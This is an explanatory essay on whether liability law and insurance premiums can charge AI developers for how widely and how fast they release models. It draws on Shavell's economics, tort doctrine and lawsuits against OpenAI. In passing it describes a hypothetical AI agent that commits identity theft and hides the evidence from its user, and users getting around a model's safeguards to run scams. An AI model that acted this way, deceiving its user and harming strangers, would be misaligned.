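# How widely and how fast AI is released, and whether liability insurance can charge for it

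## Care, activity and the price of liability insurance

An AI developer that has finished testing a model still has to decide how many people will get it, and when. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, faced that decision in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and tests, called it the best-aligned model the company had yet trained (the one whose behavior came closest to what its makers intended) and judged the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic still decided not to put the model on general sale, although its own safety policy did not require this. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, a skill that helps attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

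Testing and safeguards lower the chance that any one use of a model goes wrong, but the expected number of failures also depends on how many times the model is used. The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drew this distinction for accidents in general. A driver's care level is the precautions taken on each trip, and the activity level is the number of miles driven. For an AI model, the activity level is deployment scale, measured in users, calls, tasks or running copies. Shavell found that negligence, the most common rule of accident law, makes people pay for harm caused by carelessness but not for harm that occurs despite due care, however much they engage in the activity. If that holds for AI, a developer that tests well has no legal reason to prefer ten thousand users to a billion. This section considers whether liability insurance could provide one.

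### Two liability rules and an insurance formula

Under a negligence rule, people who cause harm pay for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. Strict liability therefore shifts residual harm, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, from victims to injurers. (Expected harm is weighted by probability, so a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss is an expected loss of $10,000.) According to Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, negligence is the usual rule for accidents between strangers in Britain, America, Germany and France, while strict liability covers particular dangers such as blasting, wild animals and nuclear materials.

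Most of the money that changes hands under either rule comes from insurers. A liability insurer promises to pay the damages its customer comes to owe other people, up to a policy limit, and charges a premium for the promise. From American figures for 1990, Shavell puts the insurers' share of all payments to accident victims at about 93.5 percent. The basic formula for the premium is short:

premium = rate × exposure

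Insurers measure exposure in units they can count, such as dollars of payroll, dollars of sales, or vehicle-years (one vehicle on the road for one year). The measure they choose is called the exposure base, and the rate is the price per unit. A haulage firm with 40 trucks and a rate of $5,000 per vehicle-year pays $200,000. If it buys ten more trucks, it pays $250,000. A good safety record may lower the firm's rate, but the firm still pays more for the extra trucks. Possible exposure bases for an AI developer include revenue, users and API calls (requests that a customer's software sends to the model), but people disagree about whether any of them tracks the risk.

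### Drivers, taxis and restaurant meals

Shavell begins with drivers and pedestrians who are strangers to each other, and treats the pedestrians' behavior as fixed. Under a negligence rule, drivers can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so they do. Some accidents still happen, but the pedestrians bear the cost. A driver deciding whether to make another trip therefore considers only how enjoyable it would be, and will go "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, however careful they are. Each extra mile adds to the amount they can expect to pay, so they make only the trips that are worth more to them than that added cost.

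In symbols, let x be the care level, y the activity level, a(x, y) the driver's benefit after the cost of care, and l(x) the expected loss per unit of activity. Social welfare is then

W = a(x, y) − y·l(x)

A strictly liable driver maximizes this. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes reasonable care maximizes only a(x, y), and so keeps driving until another mile brings no benefit. The term y·l(x) implies that doubling the miles doubles the expected harm, which may not hold for an AI model, where a single flaw can affect every user at once.

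AI developers sell what they make, which puts them closer to Shavell's taxi drivers. Competition pushes taxi fares down to cost. Under negligence, that cost includes the expense of careful driving but leaves out the injuries pedestrians suffer even when drivers are careful. Fares are therefore too low, people take too many rides, and there are too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected losses, and people take fewer rides.

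The result can differ when the victims are customers, as in Shavell's example of food poisoning at restaurants that take reasonable care. Under negligence the menu price again omits the remaining risk, which the diners now bear themselves. If they know how large it is, they take it into account and eat out the right number of times. If they underestimate it they eat out too often, and if they overestimate it, too seldom. Strict liability leads to the right number of meals whatever diners believe, because the price includes the risk and the restaurant compensates them for any loss (Shavell excepts losses that money cannot make good, such as death). A company that licenses an AI agent and knows it sometimes deletes files resembles the informed diner. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using the same model resembles the pedestrian, because they bought nothing and so cannot respond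 to the risk by buying less. The gap in negligence law therefore does most damage in cases of third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

Pedestrians can also choose how much to walk. Once both sides choose an activity level, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on the two sides' care gives both of them the right incentive. Injurers and victims must each bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, but a liability rule only divides one loss between them. Every such rule is therefore imperfect, and Shavell favors strict liability where the injurer's activity is unusual and dangerous while the victims are just going about their lives. Adding a tax on the injurer's activity to a negligence rule, which leaves victims bearing the residual harm, would solve the problem for both sides.

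Shavell thought courts don't count excessive activity as carelessness because they would know too little to judge it. A judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and would need evidence of what a driver had done long before the accident. Where the right level is easy to see, he expected courts to take it into account. His theory defines activity only by its omission from the standard of reasonable care, and anything else the standard omits, such as a firm's research into safety technology, goes wrong in the same way. The line between care and activity therefore depends on what courts are able to judge, and it can move, which is why there is a dispute over whether releasing an AI model is a matter of care or of activity.

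The model ignores the cost of running courts and assumes that injurers can pay what they owe. Shavell also admits that it does not explain why negligence dominates in practice, since by his analysis strict liability is better at least as often as not.

### An example in billions of calls

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A developer's model handles s billion calls a year. The marginal gross benefit to the developer and its customers together is 11 − s million dollars per billion calls, so the total gross benefit is 11s − s²/2 million dollars. Care costs $1 million per billion calls and cuts expected third-party harm from $5 million to $2 million per billion. The example assumes that there are no other costs, courts make no mistakes, and nobody outside the transaction gains from it.

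Care is worth taking. With it, each billion calls costs society 1 + 2 = 3, and without it, 5.

Take negligence first. A developer that skips care owes $5 million per billion calls, while a developer that takes care pays $1 million and owes nothing, so it takes care. It then expands until the next call is worth no more than the cost of care:

11 − s = 1, so s = 10

In millions of dollars, the gross benefit is 110 − 50 = 60, care costs 10 and the residual harm is 20. Welfare is therefore 60 − 10 − 20 = 30.

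Under strict liability the developer compares 3 per billion with care to 5 without, and again takes care. But the residual harm is now its own expense:

11 − s = 3, so s = 8

The gross benefit is 88 − 32 = $56 million. Care costs $8 million and the residual harm is $16 million, so welfare is 56 − 8 − 16 = $32 million.

| Rule | Care taken? | Calls (billions) | Gross benefit | Cost of care | Third-party harm | Welfare |
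|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 11 | 60.5 | 0 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Negligence | Yes | 10 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Strict liability | Yes | 8 | 56 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

All money figures are in millions of dollars. The entire $2 million difference between the last two rows comes from the ninth and tenth billion calls, which together are worth $4 million and cost $6 million.

Most of the gain in the table comes from having any liability at all, because liability gets the developer to take care. Correcting the scale adds less, especially when the residual harm is small. With these benefit figures, the loss from overuse under negligence, in millions of dollars, is half the square of the residual harm per billion calls. A residual harm of 2 gives a loss of $2 million, and 3 gives $4.5 million. If better safeguards brought the residual harm down to 0.2 at the same cost, the loss would be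 $20,000, which would hardly justify a lawsuit. Correcting the scale is therefore worth arguing about only for models that stay dangerous after careful testing. Shavell makes the same point with dogs, since it matters little if people walk friendly ones too often.

Suppose, as in the restaurant case, that the $2 million of harm per billion calls fell on customers who knew about it. They would add that $2 million to the price of $1 million per billion calls and buy 8 billion calls, even under a negligence rule. If they thought the risk was half its true size, they would buy 9 billion, and welfare would be $31.5 million.

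### How a premium carries the cost

If the strictly liable developer buys full insurance, an insurer that expects to pay $2 million per billion calls charges that rate, ignoring its own expenses and profit. At 8 billion calls, the premium is 2 × 8 = $16 million. The next billion calls would cost the developer $1 million in care and $2 million in premium, the same as if it paid the victims itself, so it stays at 8 billion.

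If the premium is instead a flat $16 million regardless of the number of calls, the next billion calls cost the developer only $1 million. The developer therefore expands to 10 billion calls, and expected harm rises to $20 million, $4 million more than the insurer collects. Insurance passes on the cost of scale only if the premium changes with scale, either during the policy or through an adjustment afterwards.

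Insurers also need a liability cost to pass on to developers. Under a perfectly working negligence rule, a careful developer never owes anything, so Shavell describes liability insurance as essentially moot. Real courts make mistakes, and firms buy cover against them, but the premium then reflects the chance of being found negligent rather than all the harm that remains despite due care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI systems, makes the general point that the further liability reaches, the further insurers can regulate what their customers do.

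Insurers can base premiums on care as well as scale, if they can observe it. Shavell imagines a building owner who would owe $1 million for a fire. Fire extinguishers cut the chance of a fire from 5 percent to 1 percent. Because an inspector can check that they are there, the fair premium for full cover drops from $50,000 to $10,000, and the owner buys them if they cost less than $40,000. It is harder for an insurer to observe how workers handle flammable materials, and an owner whose insurer pays for every fire has little reason to train them. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. The usual remedy is partial cover, which leaves the owner with enough of the loss to have a reason to take care.

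### Scale and speed

The arithmetic in the example above would be the same whether the developer opened its model to everyone on the first day or let people in over eleven months, as long as the year's total was 8 billion calls. Release speed, meaning how soon a model is released after it is built and how quickly access then widens, is a separate decision.

The release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 shows that the speed of a release can change separately from how many people it reaches. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and hardening the model, and then, at the request of the US government, released it first to trusted partners, about 20 as of June 26 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). General release followed on July 9, and the worldwide rollout took about 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Another two months of preview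 would have slowed the release but might not have changed how many people ended up with the model.

A developer can also limit the scale of a release without delaying it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model that the company sells under two names. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, so Anthropic can offer it broadly. Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted security and life-science organizations, which don't have to wait for the model to be safe for everybody.

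A premium of $2 million per billion calls charges a developer more when its model is used more, but not when the model is released faster, unless the rate is higher in the model's first weeks. Those weeks can be most of the time it spends as its developer's newest. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its more than 50 million paid subscribers only six weeks after GPT-5.4. An insurer that sets next year's rate from last year's claims would be pricing the risk of a model that customers had already stopped using.

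### Four views

If Shavell's result applies directly to AI, negligence law does not make developers pay for how widely or how fast they release it. A developer that tests to the standard courts expect can release to anyone, at any pace, while strangers bear the remaining harm. On this view, only strict liability, a tax or something similar would make the developer pay.

The opposing legal view is that releasing AI too widely or too soon is itself careless, so a negligence rule already covers it. The disagreement is about what judges can assess. They may be able to decide that a developer should have run a month's trial first, but not how many calls a model should answer.

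People who start from insurance see less of a puzzle, because insurers routinely charge for activity when they multiply a rate by an exposure. Their difficulties are practical ones, such as whether revenue, users or API calls measure the risk, and whether harm grows with use or occurs all at once through a shared flaw.

Some people argue that wide and fast use should not be charged for, because much of the good an AI model does goes to people who never pay for it. OpenAI objected to making government-approved previews the norm, arguing that they keep the best tools from users, developers and businesses. In the worked example, an outside benefit of $2 million per billion calls would be enough to make 10 billion calls the right number after all. Supporters and opponents of this view disagree about how large such benefits are compared with the residual harm.

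Whichever view of the law is right, it also matters whether slower release reduces harm or only postpones it, and whether an insurer could reward a developer for holding back.

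## The view that negligence law leaves scale and speed free of charge

When a driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the danger to others, or whether the driver needed an SUV. In 2024 the American law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts will treat AI developers the same way. A court will ask whether the developer used the standard training and testing methods, but probably not whether anyone should have released such a powerful and poorly understood model.

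Weil imagines that OpenAI trains and evaluates GPT-5 in the usual ways, and has testers attack it, before releasing it. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. The victims could recover from OpenAI only by proving that it failed to take an established precaution that would have stopped the scam. Weil thinks they would probably lose, even if OpenAI's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Doubling the number of users might double the number of such scams, but it wouldn't help the victims prove that OpenAI had left out a precaution.

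The gap is wider for AI than for cars because the established precautions work less well. Anthropic told California lawmakers considering a bill on advanced AI that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice. Weil replied that AI safety is an unsolved research problem, so best practice may not be good enough. If a model could help someone shut down a city's power grid, the responsible choice may be to hold it back until safeguards improve, but a rule that penalizes only missing safeguards gives the developer no reason to wait.

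Weil's manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026) addresses the hardest case, failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Weil as writing that in this case there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". On Weil's view, the developer then counts as careful, and strangers bear the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees because he thinks a court can find the release itself careless. Weil is predicting what judges will do, based on how they treat drivers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he still described this as something he expected.

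Similar reasoning applies to release speed. Courts judge care by what a reasonable developer would have done at the time, so a company that releases early with the best safeguards available owes nothing for harm that safeguards developed a few months later would have prevented. In the worked example, the developer's model causes $2 million of residual harm per billion calls. Suppose a replacement will arrive in two years, and waiting three months to release the model would cut the residual harm to $1 million per billion calls.

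Under negligence, the developer and its customers together gain $50 million a year whether it waits or not, so a three-month delay costs them $12.5 million. Under strict liability, they gain $32 million a year if the developer releases now and $40.5 million a year if it waits. Over the two years, releasing now brings $64 million and waiting brings about $70.9 million, so the developer waits. If the replacement were only a year away, releasing now would bring $32 million and waiting about $30.4 million, so even a strictly liable developer would release at once. Strict liability makes the developer weigh the harm that a delay would avoid, though it doesn't always slow a release.

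### What an insurer can charge for

A liability insurer charges for what its customer is likely to owe, which may be much less than the harm the customer does. If courts apply a negligence rule without error, a careful developer owes nothing, so its fair premium is zero, even though each billion calls in the worked example does $2 million of harm to strangers.

Better rating can't close this gap. Even an insurer that read every log and knew the $2 million figure exactly would expect no claims. If it charged $2 million per billion calls, a rival could undercut it. Basing the premium on users or calls instead of revenue makes no difference either, because the rate per unit is still zero.

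Actual premiums are above zero because liability insurers usually pay for their customers' legal defense and courts sometimes find careful defendants negligent. Suppose a careful developer ends up owing a share f of the residual harm. Leaving out legal costs, the fair premium is 2f million dollars per billion calls, and the developer stops at 10 − 2f billion calls. The loss from overuse is 2(1 − f)² million dollars.

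| Share of residual harm owed | Fair premium per billion calls | Calls (billions) | Harm left with victims | Loss from overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| One tenth | 0.2 | 9.8 | 17.64 | 1.62 |
| Half | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| All | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If courts wrongly held a careful developer responsible for a tenth of the harm, most of the overuse would remain. But making the developer pay for half the residual harm removes three quarters of the loss from overuse, because the calls it deters are the least valuable ones.

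Victims often have their own insurance, but it doesn't charge developers for releasing AI more widely. Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, points out that health and disability insurers don't adjust their premiums for exposure to AI products. They pay for the injury and spread the cost over all their policyholders, so the developer pays nothing. Zachary Henderson, in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), opposes applying strict liability to all AI because an AI treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He expects insurance markets to compensate most victims who have no legal claim. He may be right, but that compensation wouldn't give the developer a reason to release less.

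The insurance market may also affect the liability rule. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the availability of cover to influence decisions about how much AI liability is reasonable. Insurers have little reason to develop cover for harm that nobody is liable for, and the lack of cover could then become an argument against making developers liable for it.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

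Weil wants courts to extend strict liability, which already applies to activities such as blasting and keeping tigers, to the development of the most advanced AI. He argues that this would discourage useful innovation only where the expected harm came close to the benefits.

American courts take much of their guidance from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 20 of the Third Restatement of Torts has two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity:

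1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

The first test is about residual harm, and its economic reasoning is close to Shavell's. In a 1990 case about a chemical leak from a railroad tank car, the federal judge Richard Posner reasoned that the greater the risk of an accident, the more the law should encourage people to consider changing the activity itself. He still refused to impose strict liability in that case, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

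People disagree about whether AI passes that test. Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks it does, because the safeguards on a model that can hack will always be imperfect. His main example is an OpenAI test that led to breaches of at least four outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But by his account OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, so a court might well find it careless under ordinary negligence law. A breach that happened despite good safeguards would support his argument better. Porcaro also admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, and would have to be extended to cover stolen data or money. Unless it is, it wouldn't help the scam victims in Weil's example.

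The common-usage test is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to charge for scale. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop it. Driving is common because a large fraction of the community does it, but the Restatement also lets a court call an activity common if it is "pervasive within the community", even when a single company carries it out. Transmitting gas can count as common because the gas company's pipes run under streets throughout the community. Courts have also treated running a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks as common, although they haven't always agreed.

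Shavell imagines a town where one person does something dangerous to the neighbors. Strict liability makes sense there because it would lead that person to do it less. If many others take up the activity, each is as dangerous as the first and the total harm is larger, but strict liability no longer applies because the activity has become common. Shavell traces this exception for common activities to the First Restatement of 1938, whose advisers appear to have invented it, perhaps as a convenient way to limit strict liability. He found nothing like it in the law of any other country. In a 1994 English case about a leather firm that had polluted a city's water, the court remarked that storing chemicals doesn't escape strict liability just because the whole tanning industry does it.

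If a court treated an AI model like a gas network, the case for strict liability would weaken as the model spread. A preview with 20 partners would count as uncommon, but the same model with a billion users would count as pervasive, even though one company runs it. Strict liability would then fall away just as the number of uses, and with it the residual harm, became large. A developer that expected this would have a reason to move quickly from limited release to wide use.

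Extending Shavell's gas example to users in this way is an inference. Ramakrishnan applies the common-usage test to AI, but he counts developers rather than users. He expects it will get harder to call developers' work uncommon as more companies learn to build models with highly dangerous abilities. For now, only a few companies can afford the computing power to train a leading model, so training one still looks uncommon. A court would have to decide whether the relevant activity is training the model, releasing it or answering its users. Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that somebody would eventually argue in court that advanced AI is ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous.

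The answer may also vary from state to state. Under the Third Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability. Most American courts still use the Second Restatement, where, as Ramakrishnan notes, common usage is one of six factors. A judge weighing those factors could find that a very widely used model is still abnormally dangerous.

Ramakrishnan raises another obstacle, unrelated to how common AI is. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what their buyers do. They reason that the danger of a gun lies in its misuse, not its sale. Much of the third-party harm that grows with deployment scale is misuse of this kind. Weil answers that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. That is a good reason to expect more care from AI developers, but a weaker reason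 to make them pay once their safeguards are as good as anyone knows how to make them.

Even if courts accepted the doctrine, developers would not pay for harm beyond what their assets could cover. Suppose the $2 million of residual harm per billion calls comes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, and the developer has $100 billion in assets. It can lose only half of what it might owe, so its expected liability is $1 million per billion calls, and it expands to 9 billion calls instead of 8 billion. Insurance with a limit of $100 billion or less wouldn't change that.

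Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add a charge for the larger risk. This works only if near misses are frequent. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only 10, the charge would probably be too small to change what developers do. Courts and insurers would also need a way to estimate how bad each near miss might have been, and Weil wants technical researchers to develop one.

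*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* instead recommends strict but capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the developer alone liable. A cap makes the risk easier for insurers to cover, but it also means the developer pays nothing for harm above the cap. Weil rejects the capped liability of nuclear power plants for that reason. He argues that caps suit a system meant mainly to compensate victims, but not one meant to prevent catastrophes.

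### Product liability and the need for a defect

Strict product liability leaves much the same difficulties, even though a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless and, as Shavell notes, the common-usage test doesn't apply. The victim still has to show that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular item, such as a cracked bottle, but a dangerous tendency in an AI model is present in every copy, so it would have to be a design defect. For those, American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is much the same as asking whether the developer omitted a precaution. Under that test, if nobody knew a safer way to build the model, the developer owes nothing, however many people use it.

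A defect may be hard to prove even when it exists. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst on why victims may have trouble proving a reasonable alternative design. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) goes further and warns that it may be impossible to identify the design defect in an AI system. Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic because they think courts can apply the design standard without knowing how the system reached its decision. If they are right, more victims of badly designed models will win their cases, but victims will still bear the harm from models that nobody could have designed better.

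*Law Proofing the Future* also describes a compromise by Mihailis Diamantis, who would judge an AI system's performance against both humans and other algorithms. His test does not require looking inside the model, but it measures only how well the system does each task. A system that made fewer mistakes per task than people or its rivals could pass the test whether it did a thousand tasks or a billion.

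On one reading, American product law already makes developers liable for much of the residual harm. Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains that the Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag that inflates exactly as specified has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger gets hurt. But developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash is then a malfunction, even if the system was as safe as anyone could make it.

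Under this definition, the developer would owe for all the harm that its safety measures failed to prevent, and an insurer could charge for that liability. Geistfeld considers this a mistake and calls it a "perfection tax". By Shavell's reasoning, making injurers pay even for unavoidable accidents is not a mistake. But Geistfeld's objection still has force because the liability depends on which safety measures the developer chose to adopt, so a developer could owe less by aiming to prevent less harm.

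In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Liability still requires a defect, however, and the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to prove what caused their harm, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that it has since been dropped.

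Legislators could instead drop the requirement to prove a defect. Logue proposes a federal no-fault scheme for physical injuries from AI, modeled on workers' compensation, under which manufacturers and the companies that deploy AI would pay whether or not anyone was careless. He limits it to physical injuries because he expects them to happen independently of one another, which lets an insurer spread the risk. He leaves out AI financial advice because a market fall hits everyone at once and no insurer could cover it.

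Senate Bill 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, targets AI systems that do wrong on their own. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities through fake emails. It hides the evidence, so the user cannot notice. Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be unlawful if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable without proof that it had failed to take a precaution or that the model was defective.

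An insurer would have to charge for that liability, and the premium could rise with the number of tasks the developer's agents carried out. But the bill would not help the victims in Weil's original scam example, in which the user intended the fraud.

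## The view that releasing too widely or too soon is itself careless

Suppose a truck driver takes a long scenic route to the grocery store and hits a pedestrian on the way. Ramakrishnan agrees with Weil that few judges, if any, would let a jury hold the driver liable on the grounds that the scenery wasn't worth the danger. But he thinks an AI developer, unlike the driver, can be careless simply by releasing a model that still carries a large risk, even if nobody can name a test or safeguard the developer left out.

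If a release exposes strangers to a large risk, one can say that the developer released too much, which makes it a question of activity, or that it took too little care in its business of developing and releasing models. Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural, but he doesn't think the choice matters much, because courts can find people negligent for doing something that nobody could do without unreasonable risk to others.

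He cites two cases for this. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case about a diet drug, the court described what a drug maker may have to do, from warning about a danger to keeping the drug off the market. A company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. Lord Reid, one of the judges, wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

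These cases show that judges are willing to question an activity itself. But the cricket club won because the judges thought the chance of such an accident was too small, and a drug too harmful for anyone is an extreme case. Most AI models that hurt somebody are useful to many other people, but a court following *Lance* would have to decide that nobody should have had the model.

Ramakrishnan also cites California's standard jury instruction, under which people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation. The instruction doesn't mention activity levels. He doubts that jurors would sympathize with a developer who argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior, and he thinks this defense would invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried it. In the cases he looked at, developers said they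 had taken reasonable precautions. That is weak evidence against Weil, though, because the same defense would also work best if Weil were right.

A judge can also stop a case before it reaches a jury. Under the Third Restatement, when someone claims that merely making a product was negligent, the judge may weigh the wider social consequences and rule that the manufacturer owed no duty. Ramakrishnan explains that judges dismiss such claims when they feel unqualified to decide or defer to legislators or ordinary social norms. Those norms allow driving, even when someone takes the scenic route. He thinks they don't allow releasing an AI system that might do serious harm, but norms can change as people get used to a technology.

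### What counts as care

The argument about what to call a risky choice goes back to the legal scholar Stephen Gilles's *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992). Gilles argued that many such choices can be described as either too much activity or too little care, especially when the activity has a close substitute. For example, someone who drives to work when they could cycle can be said to drive too much or to commute carelessly. He also found that American courts judged activity levels more often than economists had assumed, and thought courts could make rules about the "timing, place and extent" of activities.

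The economist Giuseppe Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, goes further. He imagines a man who can cycle home on a long, safe track or take a shorter route along a highway. Taking the highway is careless cycling, but it is also too much of one activity, cycling on highways. The same is true of a railroad that runs too many trains. Dari Mattiacci concludes that every precaution fits both labels, so courts cannot use the labels to decide what to examine. He defines care as whatever courts examine when they decide whether someone was negligent, and activity as whatever they leave out.

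As in Shavell's theory, whether releasing a model counts as care or activity depends on what courts consider. Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept that courts ignore a driver's decision to take the scenic route, but they disagree about whether courts will ignore a developer's decision to launch a model.

Dari Mattiacci gives a reason to expect one answer or the other. Examining an extra precaution takes time and evidence, so courts should leave out precautions that are expensive to check and prevent little harm. In the worked example, a year at 10 billion calls instead of 8 billion leaves society $2 million worse off. If proving in court that 8 billion was the right number would cost $3 million, it would be better not to try. A bad launch can do far more harm than that, and the evidence may be as simple as an email from a safety researcher asking for another month.

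James Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, doubts that any general theory can settle which choices courts should examine. He also sees a drawback to examining too many. If a farmer expects a court to blame a railroad for running too many trains, the farmer has less reason to keep crops away from the engines' sparks. Similarly, a company that expected to recover its losses from whoever released a hacking model too widely might be slower to fix its own software.

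### A delay as a precaution

Release speed fits into negligence law more easily than scale does. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept a watchman on board. He reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A court could apply this formula to waiting. In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs the developer and its customers $12.5 million and halves the residual harm per call of a model that will be replaced in two years. At 10 billion calls a year, the model causes $40 million of harm over the two years if the developer releases it now, and $17.5 million if the developer waits. Waiting therefore prevents $22.5 million of harm, $10 million more than it costs, so a court that counted waiting as a precaution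 would find the early launch careless. On Weil's account, however, the court would ask only whether the developer had used the safeguards available at launch.

To use the formula, a court would need evidence of what three more months would have achieved. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts develop the law to avoid this problem for the worst failures. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or wrong if a human did it, judges would let the jury infer that the developer was negligent. Either the developer missed a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or it knew about the danger and released the model anyway. The victim wouldn't have to prove which.

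### The GPT-4o lawsuits

People suing OpenAI have made the timing of a launch part of their case. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that the chatbot encouraged him. In August 2025 they sued over GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to May 13 to beat Google's Gemini model by one day. According to the complaint, this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test the model by attacking it. Ramakrishnan lists six later suits with similar allegations. In one, the executor of the estate of a woman killed by her son also alleges that Microsoft approved the launch through a joint safety board, knowing that the testing had been cut short.

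In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

Both sides are arguing about testing, which is a matter of care under any definition. If OpenAI had started its evaluation a few months earlier, it could have launched on the same day, and the Raines would have lost this part of their case. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o without contradicting anything Weil has said.

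The families also have to show that the rushed testing caused the deaths. A longer evaluation would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to change the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Weil argues that this may be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed similar requirements before. When a manufacturer fails to warn about a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded one.

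In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve of the suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The pause covered further challenges to the complaints, in which OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to launch later. The order dealt only with how the cases would proceed, so it did not settle whether launching too soon can breach the duty of care.

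A related federal suit over the same killing also went ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but letting a suit proceed is not a finding that the defendant was careless.

Some newer claims come closer to Ramakrishnan's view. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents people suing OpenAI, announced three more suits and said it expected them to join the California group. It accused OpenAI of a "deliberate and voluntary decision to release a dangerous and defective product". One suit concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and his father asks why the company lets ChatGPT talk to children at all. The father is objecting to who gets the product, though the suits also allege design defects.

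A claim about the launch could also avoid one of OpenAI's defenses. A woman is suing the company over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. If she alleged that the release itself was careless, the court would look instead at what OpenAI knew about the model before the shooter used it.

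### The states and the advocacy groups

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one model to the next with too little testing. But a company can make unfounded safety claims about a model it released cautiously, so a win for the states on the main charge wouldn't establish that OpenAI released anything too soon.

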